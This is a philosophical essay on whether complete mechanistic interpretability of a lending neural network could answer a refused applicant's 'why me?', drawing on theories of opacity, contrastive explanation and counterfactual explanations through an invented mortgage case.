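# Levels of explanation and whether mechanistic transparency can answer "why me?"

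## An automated decision and the question it raises

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation makes wholly or largely by computer. Banks score loan applications this way, employers sort candidates, and public agencies select benefit claims for checking. The person the decision is about is called the *decision subject*. Górski reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) that many lenders still prefer simple scoring formulas that their own staff can follow. Other lenders have turned to neural networks, which learn from past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

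The people who build a neural network can inspect every number in it and still not know how it arrives at an output. In lending, this is a legal problem as well as a scientific one. A lender in the United States must state its "principal reasons" for turning down an application, yet Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow, are used in such decisions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity can be a legal barrier to using AI at all, and gave mortgage assessment as his example. Górski recounts that opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families in a number of Dutch childcare benefit cases, and that officials who relied on the results could offer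 no further insight into them.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network's outputs by its internal parts and how they interact. If it succeeded completely, could it answer a person who asks "why me?" about a decision the network made? The difficulty is partly technical, but much of it concerns what an explanation is, which philosophers studied long before lenders used neural networks.

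### The case of Ana and Ben

Ana, Ben, their lender and all the figures about them are invented. Ana earns 52,000 a year and applies for a mortgage. Her loan would be 92% of the property's value (her loan-to-value ratio), for example 184,000 for a home worth 200,000. Her credit file, the record of her past borrowing and repayment, goes back three years. The lender's neural network estimates a 9.1% risk that she will default. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 8%, so it refuses Ana.

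Ben's application matches Ana's except that his credit file goes back nine years. The network estimates his risk at 6.2%, and the lender approves him. Either of two changes to Ana's application would have got her approved too.

| Application | Loan-to-value ratio | Credit file | Estimated risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92% | 3 years | 9.1% | Refused |
| Ben | 92% | 9 years | 6.2% | Approved |
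| Ana, with a smaller loan | 88% | 3 years | 7.6% | Would be approved |
| Ana, with a longer file | 92% | 6 years | 7.4% | Would be approved |

### From application to refusal

The lender's software first converts the application into numbers on a common scale. It might express income in hundreds of thousands, the loan-to-value ratio as a fraction and the length of the credit file in decades, so that Ana's application becomes 0.52, 0.92 and 0.3. A real lender would use many more items. Ana and Ben differ only in the length of their credit files.

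These numbers go to a first layer of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a *weight*, a number that fixes how strongly that input counts and in which direction. It adds up the products, adds a constant of its own, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. The result is the unit's *activation*. Written out for three inputs:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

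For example, a unit might have a weight of 2.0 on the loan-to-value ratio, −1.5 on the credit file and −0.5 on income, and a constant of −0.8. For Ana the sum is 1.84 − 0.45 − 0.26 − 0.8 = 0.33, which the unit passes on. For Ben the credit file contributes −1.35 instead of −0.45, so the sum falls to −0.57 and the unit passes on zero. At this small scale it is fairly easy to see that the unit is active for Ana but not for Ben because its activation rises with heavy borrowing and falls with a long record.

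Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, using its own weights. This makes the later layers hard to interpret. A unit in the fourth layer combines combinations of combinations, and none of its weights has a label such as "income". A training procedure, rather than a person, set the weights, adjusting them step by step until the network's estimates fitted the lender's records of past loans.

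The last layer produces a single score, z, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns into a number between 0 and 1. The lender reads this number as a probability. Ana's score of −2.30 gives 9.1%, and Ben's score of −2.72 gives 6.2%.

At that point the network has finished, and its output is only an estimate. The refusal comes from a separate rule that compares the estimate with 8%, a threshold that people at the lender chose. If they had chosen 10%, the same network with the same weights would still have produced 9.1%, and Ana would have her mortgage.

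### Features, circuits and how much researchers know

A list of a network's weights and activations describes its arithmetic completely but explains little, so researchers look for larger units that a person can understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad survey of the field, sets two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. The analysis must deal with the network's internal parts, and it must support causal claims, which researchers establish by changing those parts and watching what happens to the output. A method that only ranks the inputs by importance, such as one showing that Ana's credit file counted for more than her income, does not meet the first condition.

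A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. A single unit sometimes represents a feature, but one unit may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for a direction in the activations, which is a weighted mixture of many units. By Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activity must both predict the presence of the concept and causally affect behaviour associated with it. If Ana's lender had a network with a "thin credit record" feature, its activity would be high for short files and low for long ones, and an engineer who artificially lowered it would change the risk estimate. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with a language model. Amodei recalls that they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

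The word has a second use that causes confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the thing in the network that carries information and for the property in the world that the information is about. The length of Ana's credit file is a fact about her, but the pattern of activations that represents it is part of the lender's network. An explanation that switches between the two may sound as if it is about Ana when it is about the software.

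A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out one piece of a network's computation. Barez and colleagues define it formally as a subgraph, which is a portion of the diagram that shows the whole computation as components joined by arrows. Amodei gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then activates "Austin". In the lender's network, one could imagine a circuit that raises the estimated risk only when "thin credit record" and "high borrowing" are both active.

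Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Each component of a transformer reads from a shared set of activations and adds its output to it, so the final state is the initial encoding of the text plus everything the components have added. This additive structure helps researchers separate one component's contribution from another's. A lender's network might well have a different and much smaller design, but the concepts of weight, activation, feature and circuit still apply.

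As of late 2026, researchers are far from understanding any large model as a whole. Amodei reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours only partly explained and are hard to scale to the largest models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise finds a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and explaining reasoning or planning in a frontier system.

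### Supposing the knowledge complete

Better methods could remove these shortcomings, and with them any objection to mechanistic explanation that depends on them. To find out whether other obstacles would remain, we can suppose the shortcomings are gone. Amodei does this in passing when he asks what use it would be to have found a model's concepts and circuits: "suppose, even, that we know all of them". He is concerned with diagnosing dangerous models and hopes for something like a medical scan, but we can suppose the same thing in Ana's case.

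*Mechanistic transparency* is the idealised state in which everything about a network's weights, features and circuits is known and understood. For Ana's lender, it would mean that someone knows every weight and every activation her application produced, has correctly identified every feature, and can trace each circuit from the application to the 9.1% estimate. This person could also work out what the estimate would have been after any change to the application or the network. The idealised state leaves no pathway undiscovered, whereas a standing worry in actual research is that an investigator may find one pathway that contributes to an output and miss others that contribute as much.

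The supposition is also generous because it assumes, for now, that complete mechanistic understanding of a network exists. Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question what such understanding amounts to, since people choose the labels and the level of description, and more than one description may fit the same behaviour. The supposition does not cover everything that contributed to Ana's refusal. It leaves out the past loans on which the lender trained the network and the meeting at which somebody proposed 8%.

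### What "why?" can ask for

Ana could be asking for any of three things. She may want a *cause*, something that brought about the refusal. She may want the decider's *reason*, the consideration on which someone based the decision against her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes reasons in much this way, as aspects of the particular case that motivated the decision. Or she may want a *justification*, an account of why refusing her was right or at least acceptable. A justification need not describe how anyone reached the decision, according to a survey passage that *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes as typical of how AI researchers use the word.

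When a person makes the decision, its causes, the person's reason for it and its justification can easily differ. If a loan officer turns Ana down late on a Friday, tiredness may be among the causes, if the officer would have looked harder at her file on a Monday morning. The officer's reason is that three years of credit history seemed too little to go on. That reason can be sincere and still fail to justify the refusal, which depends on things such as how people with short files in fact repay and whether it is fair to hold a short file against someone young or newly arrived in the country. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* gives an example in the applicant's favour, in which heavy debt or an unstable job history may outweigh a very high salary that many people assume is enough to warrant approval.

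In Ana's actual case, the causes lie at least partly in the network. It is much less clear whether anything in the network counts as making decisions for reasons, and philosophers disagree about it.

### Two simple answers

The question is whether mechanistic transparency would be enough to tell Ana why the lender refused her. One simple answer is yes, once the model is understood. Only arithmetic and one comparison with 8% came between her application and her refusal. Someone who understood all the arithmetic would know everything in the network that raised or lowered her estimate, and by how much. If Ana still had no answer, the only work left would be to explain this in words she could follow. The legal literature gives this view some support. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, holds that people can contest an automated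 decision only if they understand how the model works and why it reached that decision. Amodei also expects interpretability to give Anthropic an advantage in industries that place a high value on explained decisions.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out three aims for an explanation to the person affected: to help them understand why the decision was made, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change to get a better result. It argues that none of these requires explaining the system's internal logic. A clerk could have found Ana's two routes to approval by resubmitting her application with altered figures. If that is right, mechanistic knowledge is unnecessary for some of what she wants, though it might be sufficient for all of it.

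The other simple answer is "no, never", and Górski comes close to it, using credit scoring as his example. Some of his evidence concerns present tools. Lawyers who saw the output of common explanation methods, passages of text with the influential fragments marked, were unsure what to make of it. This does little to undermine "yes", because complete understanding might yield something far more readable. But Górski also argues that even all of the lender's source code, weights and training data would not be enough for an applicant, because how a decider arrives at a decision is different from how the decider justifies it. People expect a judge to justify a verdict with the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with the neuron firing patterns that accompanied it. On this view, even a perfect account of the lender's circuits would not give Ana a justification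 for her refusal.

Williams and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as aiming mainly at scientific understanding for researchers and developers, not the public. A sceptic will take this as a sign that the field was never going to answer Ana. A defender can reply that somebody at the lender could translate that knowledge for her.

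## Kinds of opacity and which of them mechanistic interpretability could remove

People call the lender's network *opaque* when the lender keeps it secret, when Ana cannot read technical material, or when nobody at the lender understands it either. Someone at the lender who can explain it in plain language could help Ana only if reading technical material is her sole difficulty. Mechanistic interpretability would not change all three situations.

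### Opaque to whom, and about what

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" may refer either to a property of AI systems or to the situation of the people who deal with them. An influential definition from the philosophy of computer simulation combines the two. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for knowing about it. Which parts matter can vary from person to person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include.

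Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant. A person can know all the elements if each is a large stretch of the computation, because there are only a few. If each is a single addition, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one matters. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make relevance depend on the person's interests. Beisbart had already rejected this view, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

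One way to avoid the difficulty is to define opacity relative to a question as well as a person. The network is opaque to Ana on the question "why was I refused?" if she is not in a position to know and understand the answer, whether or not she ever asks. The same network can be transparent to an engineer on which units were active but opaque to that engineer on whether the estimate is any good.

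### Secrecy, literacy and scale

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Fleisher summarises in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). One is deliberate secrecy, where companies withhold their code as a trade secret. Fleisher's examples are Facebook's newsfeed and the criminal-justice tool COMPAS. Mechanistic interpretability cannot remove this opacity, and secrecy can prevent the research from starting, since an outsider without the weights has nothing to analyse. The lender's developers have access, and a regulator may have the power to demand it, but Ana probably does not.

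Another source of opacity is a lack of technical literacy. Even algorithms much simpler than neural networks take some training to follow. A regulator can hire people with that training, but a complete mechanistic account might make the problem worse for Ana, because it would be far longer than anything the lender could show her today.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and character of machine learning. Training fits so many weights at once that the result need not match how people reason or the categories they use. This opacity affects developers too, and it is the kind mechanistic interpretability aims at.

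### Algorithm, code and run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy and classifies the kinds that remain even for skilled people. Her scheme draws on the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which Carlos Zednik has also applied to opaque AI.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. A machine learning system has at least two algorithms, the training procedure and whatever the network learned from it. Ana's lender knows the training procedure, because its engineers chose it, but not what the network learned. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data.

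Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were meant to calculate, but discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Conversely, someone with the weights and an input image could trace the computation through the thousands of units in a small image classifier and predict its answer, but still not know why it classified the image correctly. Creel says a step-by-step record of a diagnostic network's workings would be useless to doctors who wanted to know the grounds for a diagnosis.

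Mechanistic transparency would by definition provide both functional and structural transparency. A regulator with access and expert staff could share that knowledge.

The supposition provides only part of run transparency. It includes every activation that Ana's application produced, so it would expose a hardware fault that altered a number partway through, but it does not guarantee that the input data were correct. Suppose Ana's credit file goes back only three years because the credit bureau failed to match an older account in her previous surname. The network would process "three years" correctly, and no study of its circuits would reveal the mistake. Ana could notice it more easily than the developer, provided somebody tells her which figure the lender used.

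Creel gives the example of scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, some of which use the number of previous arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, these scores inherit the bias. Creel points out that nobody can find this bias by looking at the algorithm or the code, because finding it requires knowing how people collected the data.

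### Processes too large for a person to know

Humphreys also defines a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in it. A printout of all the activations behind Ana's 9.1% could be just as unhelpful.

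Mechanistic transparency removes essential opacity if the network's behaviour follows patterns that people can state, because those patterns are then the relevant elements and a person can know them. But if the shortest accurate account is about as long as the computation, no human could ever be in the idealised state. We supposed only that someone understands the network, not that they are human.

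Kästner and Crook describe an encouraging case. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found a circuit for detecting curves that spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They traced the connections back to the input and used artificial images to check that the units respond to curves in general, not just to particular curved objects. They also set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the same design, and it responded much as the original did. The algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe. Units that respond to simple edges feed units that respond to lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors.

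People already have a word for curves, but Fleisher expects many of the features that networks track to be complex and to seem inscrutable or arbitrary to us. Some opacity would then remain even if we knew exactly what each unit tracks. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists often invent concepts for unfamiliar things, and see little reason to think that networks contain anything people could never grasp. That seems reasonable as a research policy, but it does not show that Ana would recognise the concept that counted against her.

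### Evidence about borrowers and the lender's purposes

A person might understand the network completely and still not know whether it is right about borrowers. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that what scientists can understand through such a model is limited mainly by a lack of empirical evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon it is about, rather than by complexity. She calls this *link uncertainty*. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) explains Sullivan's view that until researchers reduce that uncertainty, the model provides only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something could come about.

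Sullivan writes about scientists who use models to study the world, but Ana's question also depends on the link between model and world if she wants to know whether the lender had good reason to consider her a credit risk. Perfect knowledge of the circuits might show that the network treats a short credit file as a sign of risk, but it would not show that about 91 in every 1,000 applicants like Ana default. The lender needs repayment records for that, and it has few because it refuses everyone above its 8% cutoff and never finds out which of them would have repaid.

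Knowing the network's internals still helps investigators, because they can see what it relies on and therefore which correlations to test. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when mistakes would do more harm, people need both stronger evidence about the link between the model and the phenomenon and more transparency about the model.

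Mechanistic interpretability could not reveal the lender's purposes. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022) separates epistemic transparency from transparency about values, and lists how developers formulate a problem among the points where values enter. Ana's lender chose to predict default, but it could have predicted whether a borrower who missed a payment would catch up. The weights reflect that choice, but nobody could tell from them why the lender made it or why it settled on 8%.

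The table shows whether mechanistic transparency would remove each kind of opacity. It assumes that the lender's developers have complete knowledge of the network and that the regulator has the power to inspect it.

| Source of opacity | Developer | Regulator | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | Not a problem | No; legal powers may | No; the lender must disclose |
| Lack of technical literacy | Not a problem | No; expert staff can | No; someone must translate |
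| What the network learned | Yes | Yes, with access and experts | Only through a simpler account |
| How the weights carry it out | Yes | Yes, with access and experts | Only through a simpler account |
| What happened in Ana's run | Yes, except errors in her data | Yes, except errors in her data | Partly; she can check her own data |
| Size beyond human grasp | Only if there are patterns people can state | Same condition | Same condition, plus translation |
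| Whether the correlation holds among borrowers | No | No | No |
| The lender's purposes | No; colleagues may know | No | No |

### From the whole system to one decision

Kästner and Crook's philosophical case for mechanistic interpretability is mostly about whole systems. They describe most research on explainable AI as "divide and conquer" because researchers develop separate methods for particular audiences and situations. These methods can identify which inputs mattered or which changes would have altered a result, but they do not show how the trained network's parts work together. People need to know this to predict the network's behaviour in new situations and correct it.

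They illustrate the difference with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. No one had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. A method that highlighted the label as the important part of the image would have been correct but would not have explained why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

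The CLIP case suggests that understanding a whole system can help explain a single output. A clerk who resubmits Ana's application with altered figures can tell her that the length of her credit file mattered. Someone who understood the network might add that a short file weighs heavily only when the loan is large relative to the property's value. That would explain why she would have been approved with the same three-year file if she had asked to borrow 88% of the property's value. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, likewise expects mechanistic explanation to show how specific computations produce individual decisions.

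But Kästner and Crook also accept that simpler methods are enough to explain some individual outputs, and they praise counterfactual explanations for telling people which changes would have produced the result they wanted. They doubt that mechanistic research is always worthwhile outside high-stakes uses. A general account of the network also can't explain anything about Ana without her own figures. Creel warns that transparency about one path through a program cannot replace transparency about the whole program, or vice versa. Knowledge of the whole system may benefit Ana mostly indirectly, if it allows a regulator to find a fault that affects thousands of applicants.

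### Understanding through a simpler model

On Fleisher's account, a system is explainable to someone if it comes with an explanation that puts that person in a position to understand why it made the decision. The person understands if they accept some information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it, for example to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding comes in degrees, and the information may be simplified.

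Fleisher's main example of a simplifying method is LIME. It makes many altered copies of an application, has the network score each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The figures already given for Ana would fit this rule:

estimated risk (%) = 9.1 − 0.57 × (extra years of credit history) − 0.375 × (percentage points off the loan-to-value ratio)

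Ana can use this. It suggests that about two more years of credit history, or a loan-to-value ratio about three points lower, would bring her below 8%. It is less accurate for cases less like hers. For a nine-year file like Ben's, it gives 5.7%, while the network gives 6.2%.

Critics such as Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, consider this kind of explanation a rationalisation that produces only "ersatz understanding". They point out that the simple rule works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent real understanding, because good scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, yet it is roughly right in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. He concedes that current methods often give conflicting answers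 about which inputs mattered, so successful uses may be rare for now.

Complete mechanistic knowledge would help here even if Ana never saw any of it. Developers could check a simple rule against the network's workings and tell her where the rule stops being reliable. This would answer much of the charge of rationalisation, and Ana could understand a well-chosen rule without technical training. But mechanistic knowledge would not make the lender disclose anything. It also would not supply what Fleisher calls a normative explanation, the moral reasons for treating her as the lender did, although he thinks that giving those reasons honestly requires an accurate account of what drove the decision. The lender could explain Ana's 9.1% clearly and accurately without telling her why it set the cutoff at 8%, or whether people with three-year files default more often.

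## What "why me?" asks: contrast, context and relevance

When Ana says "why me?", she could be asking about her 9.1%, about the lender's cutoff or about how borrowers like her repay. Philosophers of explanation have worked out how the same words can express several questions, and what counts as an answer to each.

### The tower and its shadow

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), van Fraassen tells a story about having tea on a terrace with an old French nobleman, the Chevalier. As a tower's shadow moves towards them, the narrator asks why the shadow has to be so long. The Chevalier answers that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor of his greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. Since light travels in straight lines and nobody can move the sun, the tower's height determines the shadow's length.

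That night a housemaid gives the narrator a different explanation. The Chevalier built the tower where he had killed a maid he loved, and he vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. The tower had to be that high to cast a long enough shadow.

The trigonometry is the same in both accounts, but the Chevalier explains the shadow by the tower's height, while the housemaid explains the height by the shadow the tower was built to cast. Van Fraassen concludes that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, which includes what the questioner wants to know. Similarly, an employee at the lender might explain Ana's refusal by the 8% cutoff, or explain the cutoff by the kind of applicant the lender wanted to refuse.

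### The parts of a why-question

On van Fraassen's theory, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact that the questioner wants explained. The *contrast class* is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing counts as an explanatory factor. He writes the question as

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

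where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. The words rarely state all three, so the context has to supply the rest. If someone asks why blood circulates, for example, "because the heart pumps it" is relevant to a request for the mechanism, and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" is relevant to a request for the function.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true, every other member of X is false, and A is relevant, meaning that it bears the relation R to P and X. Van Fraassen thinks that "because" only signals this relevance. He does not require A to be a cause unless the questioner is asking for causes.

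A direct answer can still be a poor one. Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over its alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates the last test with a university that admits a smaller proportion of women than of men. Each department admits both at about the same rate, but women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. The department Janet applied to therefore explains her rejection better than her sex does. If Ana suspected that the lender had refused her for being young, an analyst could similarly check whether age makes any difference among applicants with equally long files. Van Fraassen says he is less confident about these tests than about the rest of his theory.

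### Questions that need correcting

A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that nothing else in its contrast class is true, and that at least one relevant fact answers it. A *corrective answer* denies one of these presuppositions. If the lender had also refused Ben, "why me rather than Ben?" would need a corrective answer, and an employee would have no reason to look for a difference between the two applicants.

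A false presupposition about relevance is easier to overlook. Van Fraassen imagines being asked why he got up at seven. He can answer that the milkman's clatter woke him if the questioner wants to know what led up to it, but if the questioner wants a motive, he has to say that he had no reason, really, and got up from habit.

Suppose Ana assumes that a loan officer read her application and wants to know what the officer held against her, but nobody read it. If the lender says only "Your credit file was short", which is true, she will still believe that a person judged her file inadequate. The lender should correct her first. Van Fraassen says that a question *arises* in a context when the people there accept that its topic is true and the alternatives are false, and accept nothing that contradicts its other presuppositions. Ana's question arises for her, but not for an employee who knows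 that no officer was involved.

### Ana compared with Ben, and with herself

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated contrast with an apocryphal story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. In the version told in Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why he robbed instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, for example, corner shops. A lender that tells Ana "your risk score was too high" may be making the same mistake. Its answer explains why it refused her rather than approving her, but doesn't help if she wants to know what distinguished her from people it approved.

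In *Making a Difference*, Lipton sets out a *difference condition* for such comparisons. An answer to "why this rather than that?" must give a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of what did not happen. Suppose Smith has paresis, a brain disease that can follow untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he rather than Jones became ill. If both had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's illness, but it does not explain why he became ill and Jones did not.

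By this condition, the length of Ana's file is the only item in her application that can explain why the lender refused her rather than Ben. Her loan-to-value ratio raised her estimate, but it cannot explain the difference because Ben's ratio is the same. If Ana compared herself with someone who had a three-year file but wanted to borrow only 88%, the explanation would be the ratio instead of the file.

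Lipton arrived at his condition partly by criticising David Lewis. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis proposed that an answer should give a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative happened. This test is too easy to pass. Ana's ratio passes it even though Ben's is identical, because her ratio helped to cause her refusal and would not have caused Ben to be refused, since his own ratio would have done that.

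The question "Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?" involves only Ana. A change to either her ratio or her file could have got her approved, so the lender can cite either, and neither is the only answer. Lipton admits that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. With one applicant, we have to compare Ana with Ana as she might have been. He thinks people often want that comparison anyway. On his view, Ben stands in for Ana as she might have been, which lets her ask what would have had to be different about her while everything she shares with him stays fixed.

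Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that these are two kinds of contrast and that philosophers have confused them because people use "rather than" for both. Approval and refusal are incompatible outcomes of one application, and they form a contrast class. Ana and Ben are a *contrast of parallels*, two cases that could have ended the same way. Explaining the difference between them requires applying the same generalisation twice, to show why her estimate was above 8% and why his was below. But if the lender had money for only one more loan and gave it to the applicant with the lowest risk, Ben's approval would be part of the reason for Ana's refusal, and there would be a single question.

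In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober denies that every contrastive answer must satisfy Lipton's condition, because sometimes one cause both produces the outcome and prevents the alternative. Sutton's belief that a bank held more money than a sweet shop explains both why he robbed the bank and why he didn't rob the shop. In the same way, an estimate of 9.1% under an 8% rule both produced Ana's refusal and prevented her approval. Sober's objection seems right for the single-applicant question, but it does not make the shared ratio an explanation of the difference between Ana and Ben.

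An answer can still cite the network's parts. The unit described earlier, which was active for Ana but not for Ben, meets Lipton's condition if it raised her estimate. An engineer who asked "why Ana rather than Ben?" might want that answer. Ana wants an answer about her application, so the unit is a bad answer for her because it doesn't stand in the relevance relation her question requires, even if it explains the contrast.

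Lipton also imagines that his car is belching black smoke and God gives him a full explanation, with all the laws and conditions from which the smoke follows. He remarks that this "may not be much help", because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and if he removed one of those, the engine might stop. He needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*. A complete record of Ana's run would have the same defect, since much of the arithmetic that produced her 9.1% also took place in Ben's run.

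Mechanistic transparency provides more than Lipton's God does, because it also reveals what the estimate would have been after any change. Someone with that knowledge could compare the two runs and trace the whole difference to the file, but they would first have to know that Ana had Ben in mind as the comparison.

### Other questions in the same two words

Ana may want to know several other things when she asks "why me?". The table gives examples of the right kind of answer, some of which assume further facts about the lender.

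| What Ana may mean | Contrast | What counts as relevant | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse me? | Refusal or approval | Items in her application that affected the outcome | "Your loan was 92% of the property's value; at 88% we would have approved you." |
| Why me rather than Ben? | Her outcome and his | Differences between them that affected the outcomes | "His credit file goes back nine years." |
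| Why that criterion? | Length of file or another measure, such as rent payments | The purposes, evidence and events that led to its use | "The network learned it from our past loans." |
| Why did the lender judge me by it? | Applying the rule to her or making an exception | The lender's policy and the facts that bring her under it | "We make no exception for people new to the country." |
| What may I do now? | The courses open to her | Steps within her power, and her rights | "Borrow 8,000 less, or ask for a person to review the decision." |
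| Why should I bear this? | A loss to her or to somebody else | Considerations that bear on whether it is fair | "If we lent at this risk, other borrowers would pay more." |

Someone who understood the network and had the two applications and the cutoff could answer the questions about refusal and about Ben. The question "Why that criterion?" may rest on an assumption that needs correcting first. Training set the weights, so no one decided how much a short file should count. If Ana thinks a committee decided that three years was too short, she should be told that this did not happen.

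"Why did the lender judge me by it?" is about policy. The network's weights are the same whether the lender applies the estimate to everybody or sends unusual cases to a loan officer, so examining them can't show why Ana got no exception. People also often ask "why?" to find out "What may I do now?", though that is not strictly a why-question. The answer depends partly on how the network responds to altered applications and partly on the lender's procedures and the law.

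"Why should I bear this?" fits van Fraassen's theory least well. He was writing about science, and he thought that people who ask for a scientific explanation always want descriptive information. Ana may already have all of that information and still want to know why it is acceptable for her to go without a home while the lender avoids a risk. One could add a relevance relation for considerations of fairness, but the theory wouldn't help anyone decide which considerations are good ones.

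### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to a person's case that would have altered the decision. It answers the contrastive question "why refused rather than approved?" Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

A computer can search for such changes. Let x be Ana's application and f(x) the network's estimate for it. The program looks for an altered application x′ that

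makes d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≤ 8%

where d measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The program needs only the network's outputs, so nobody has to understand the mechanism.

Somebody has to choose d, and the choice can change the explanation. By the simple rule from earlier, Ana needs either about two more years of credit history or a loan small enough to lower the ratio by about three percentage points. If the programmer treats one year as equal to one point, the nearest change is two more years. If one year equals four points, because people can save for a deposit but can't speed up their credit history, the nearest change is the smaller loan. The network is the same in both cases, and Ana could reasonably ask for both answers.

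A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application, which may not correspond to any simple change in the applicant's life. She can lengthen her credit file only by waiting. Meanwhile, her income may change, and the lender may retrain the network or move the cutoff. "You would have been approved with a six-year file" is true of the lender's original decision, but it does not guarantee her a mortgage in three years.

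The method is weaker as a basis for contesting a decision. Ana learns that the length of her file mattered, which might lead her to challenge its use, but she does not learn why it mattered. The network could have picked up a real connection between long records and repayment, or it could be using file length as a rough substitute for age. The statement would be true in either case, though mechanistic research might distinguish the two. A counterfactual explanation also takes the criterion as given and shows Ana how to meet it, so it does not answer "why that criterion?" or "why should I bear this?".

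### Explanations that do not help people make sense of events

People also ask "why me?" when they cannot come to terms with something bad that has happened. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, use the term *hermeneutic harm* for the emotional and psychological pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of an event in one's life. It is usually a secondary harm that follows another, as trauma can follow a mugging. Drawing on psychological research, they say that people make sense of an event by revising either their expectations or their understanding of the event to close the gap between the two. When another agent caused the harm, people look for that agent's motives. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was murdered under apartheid, told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

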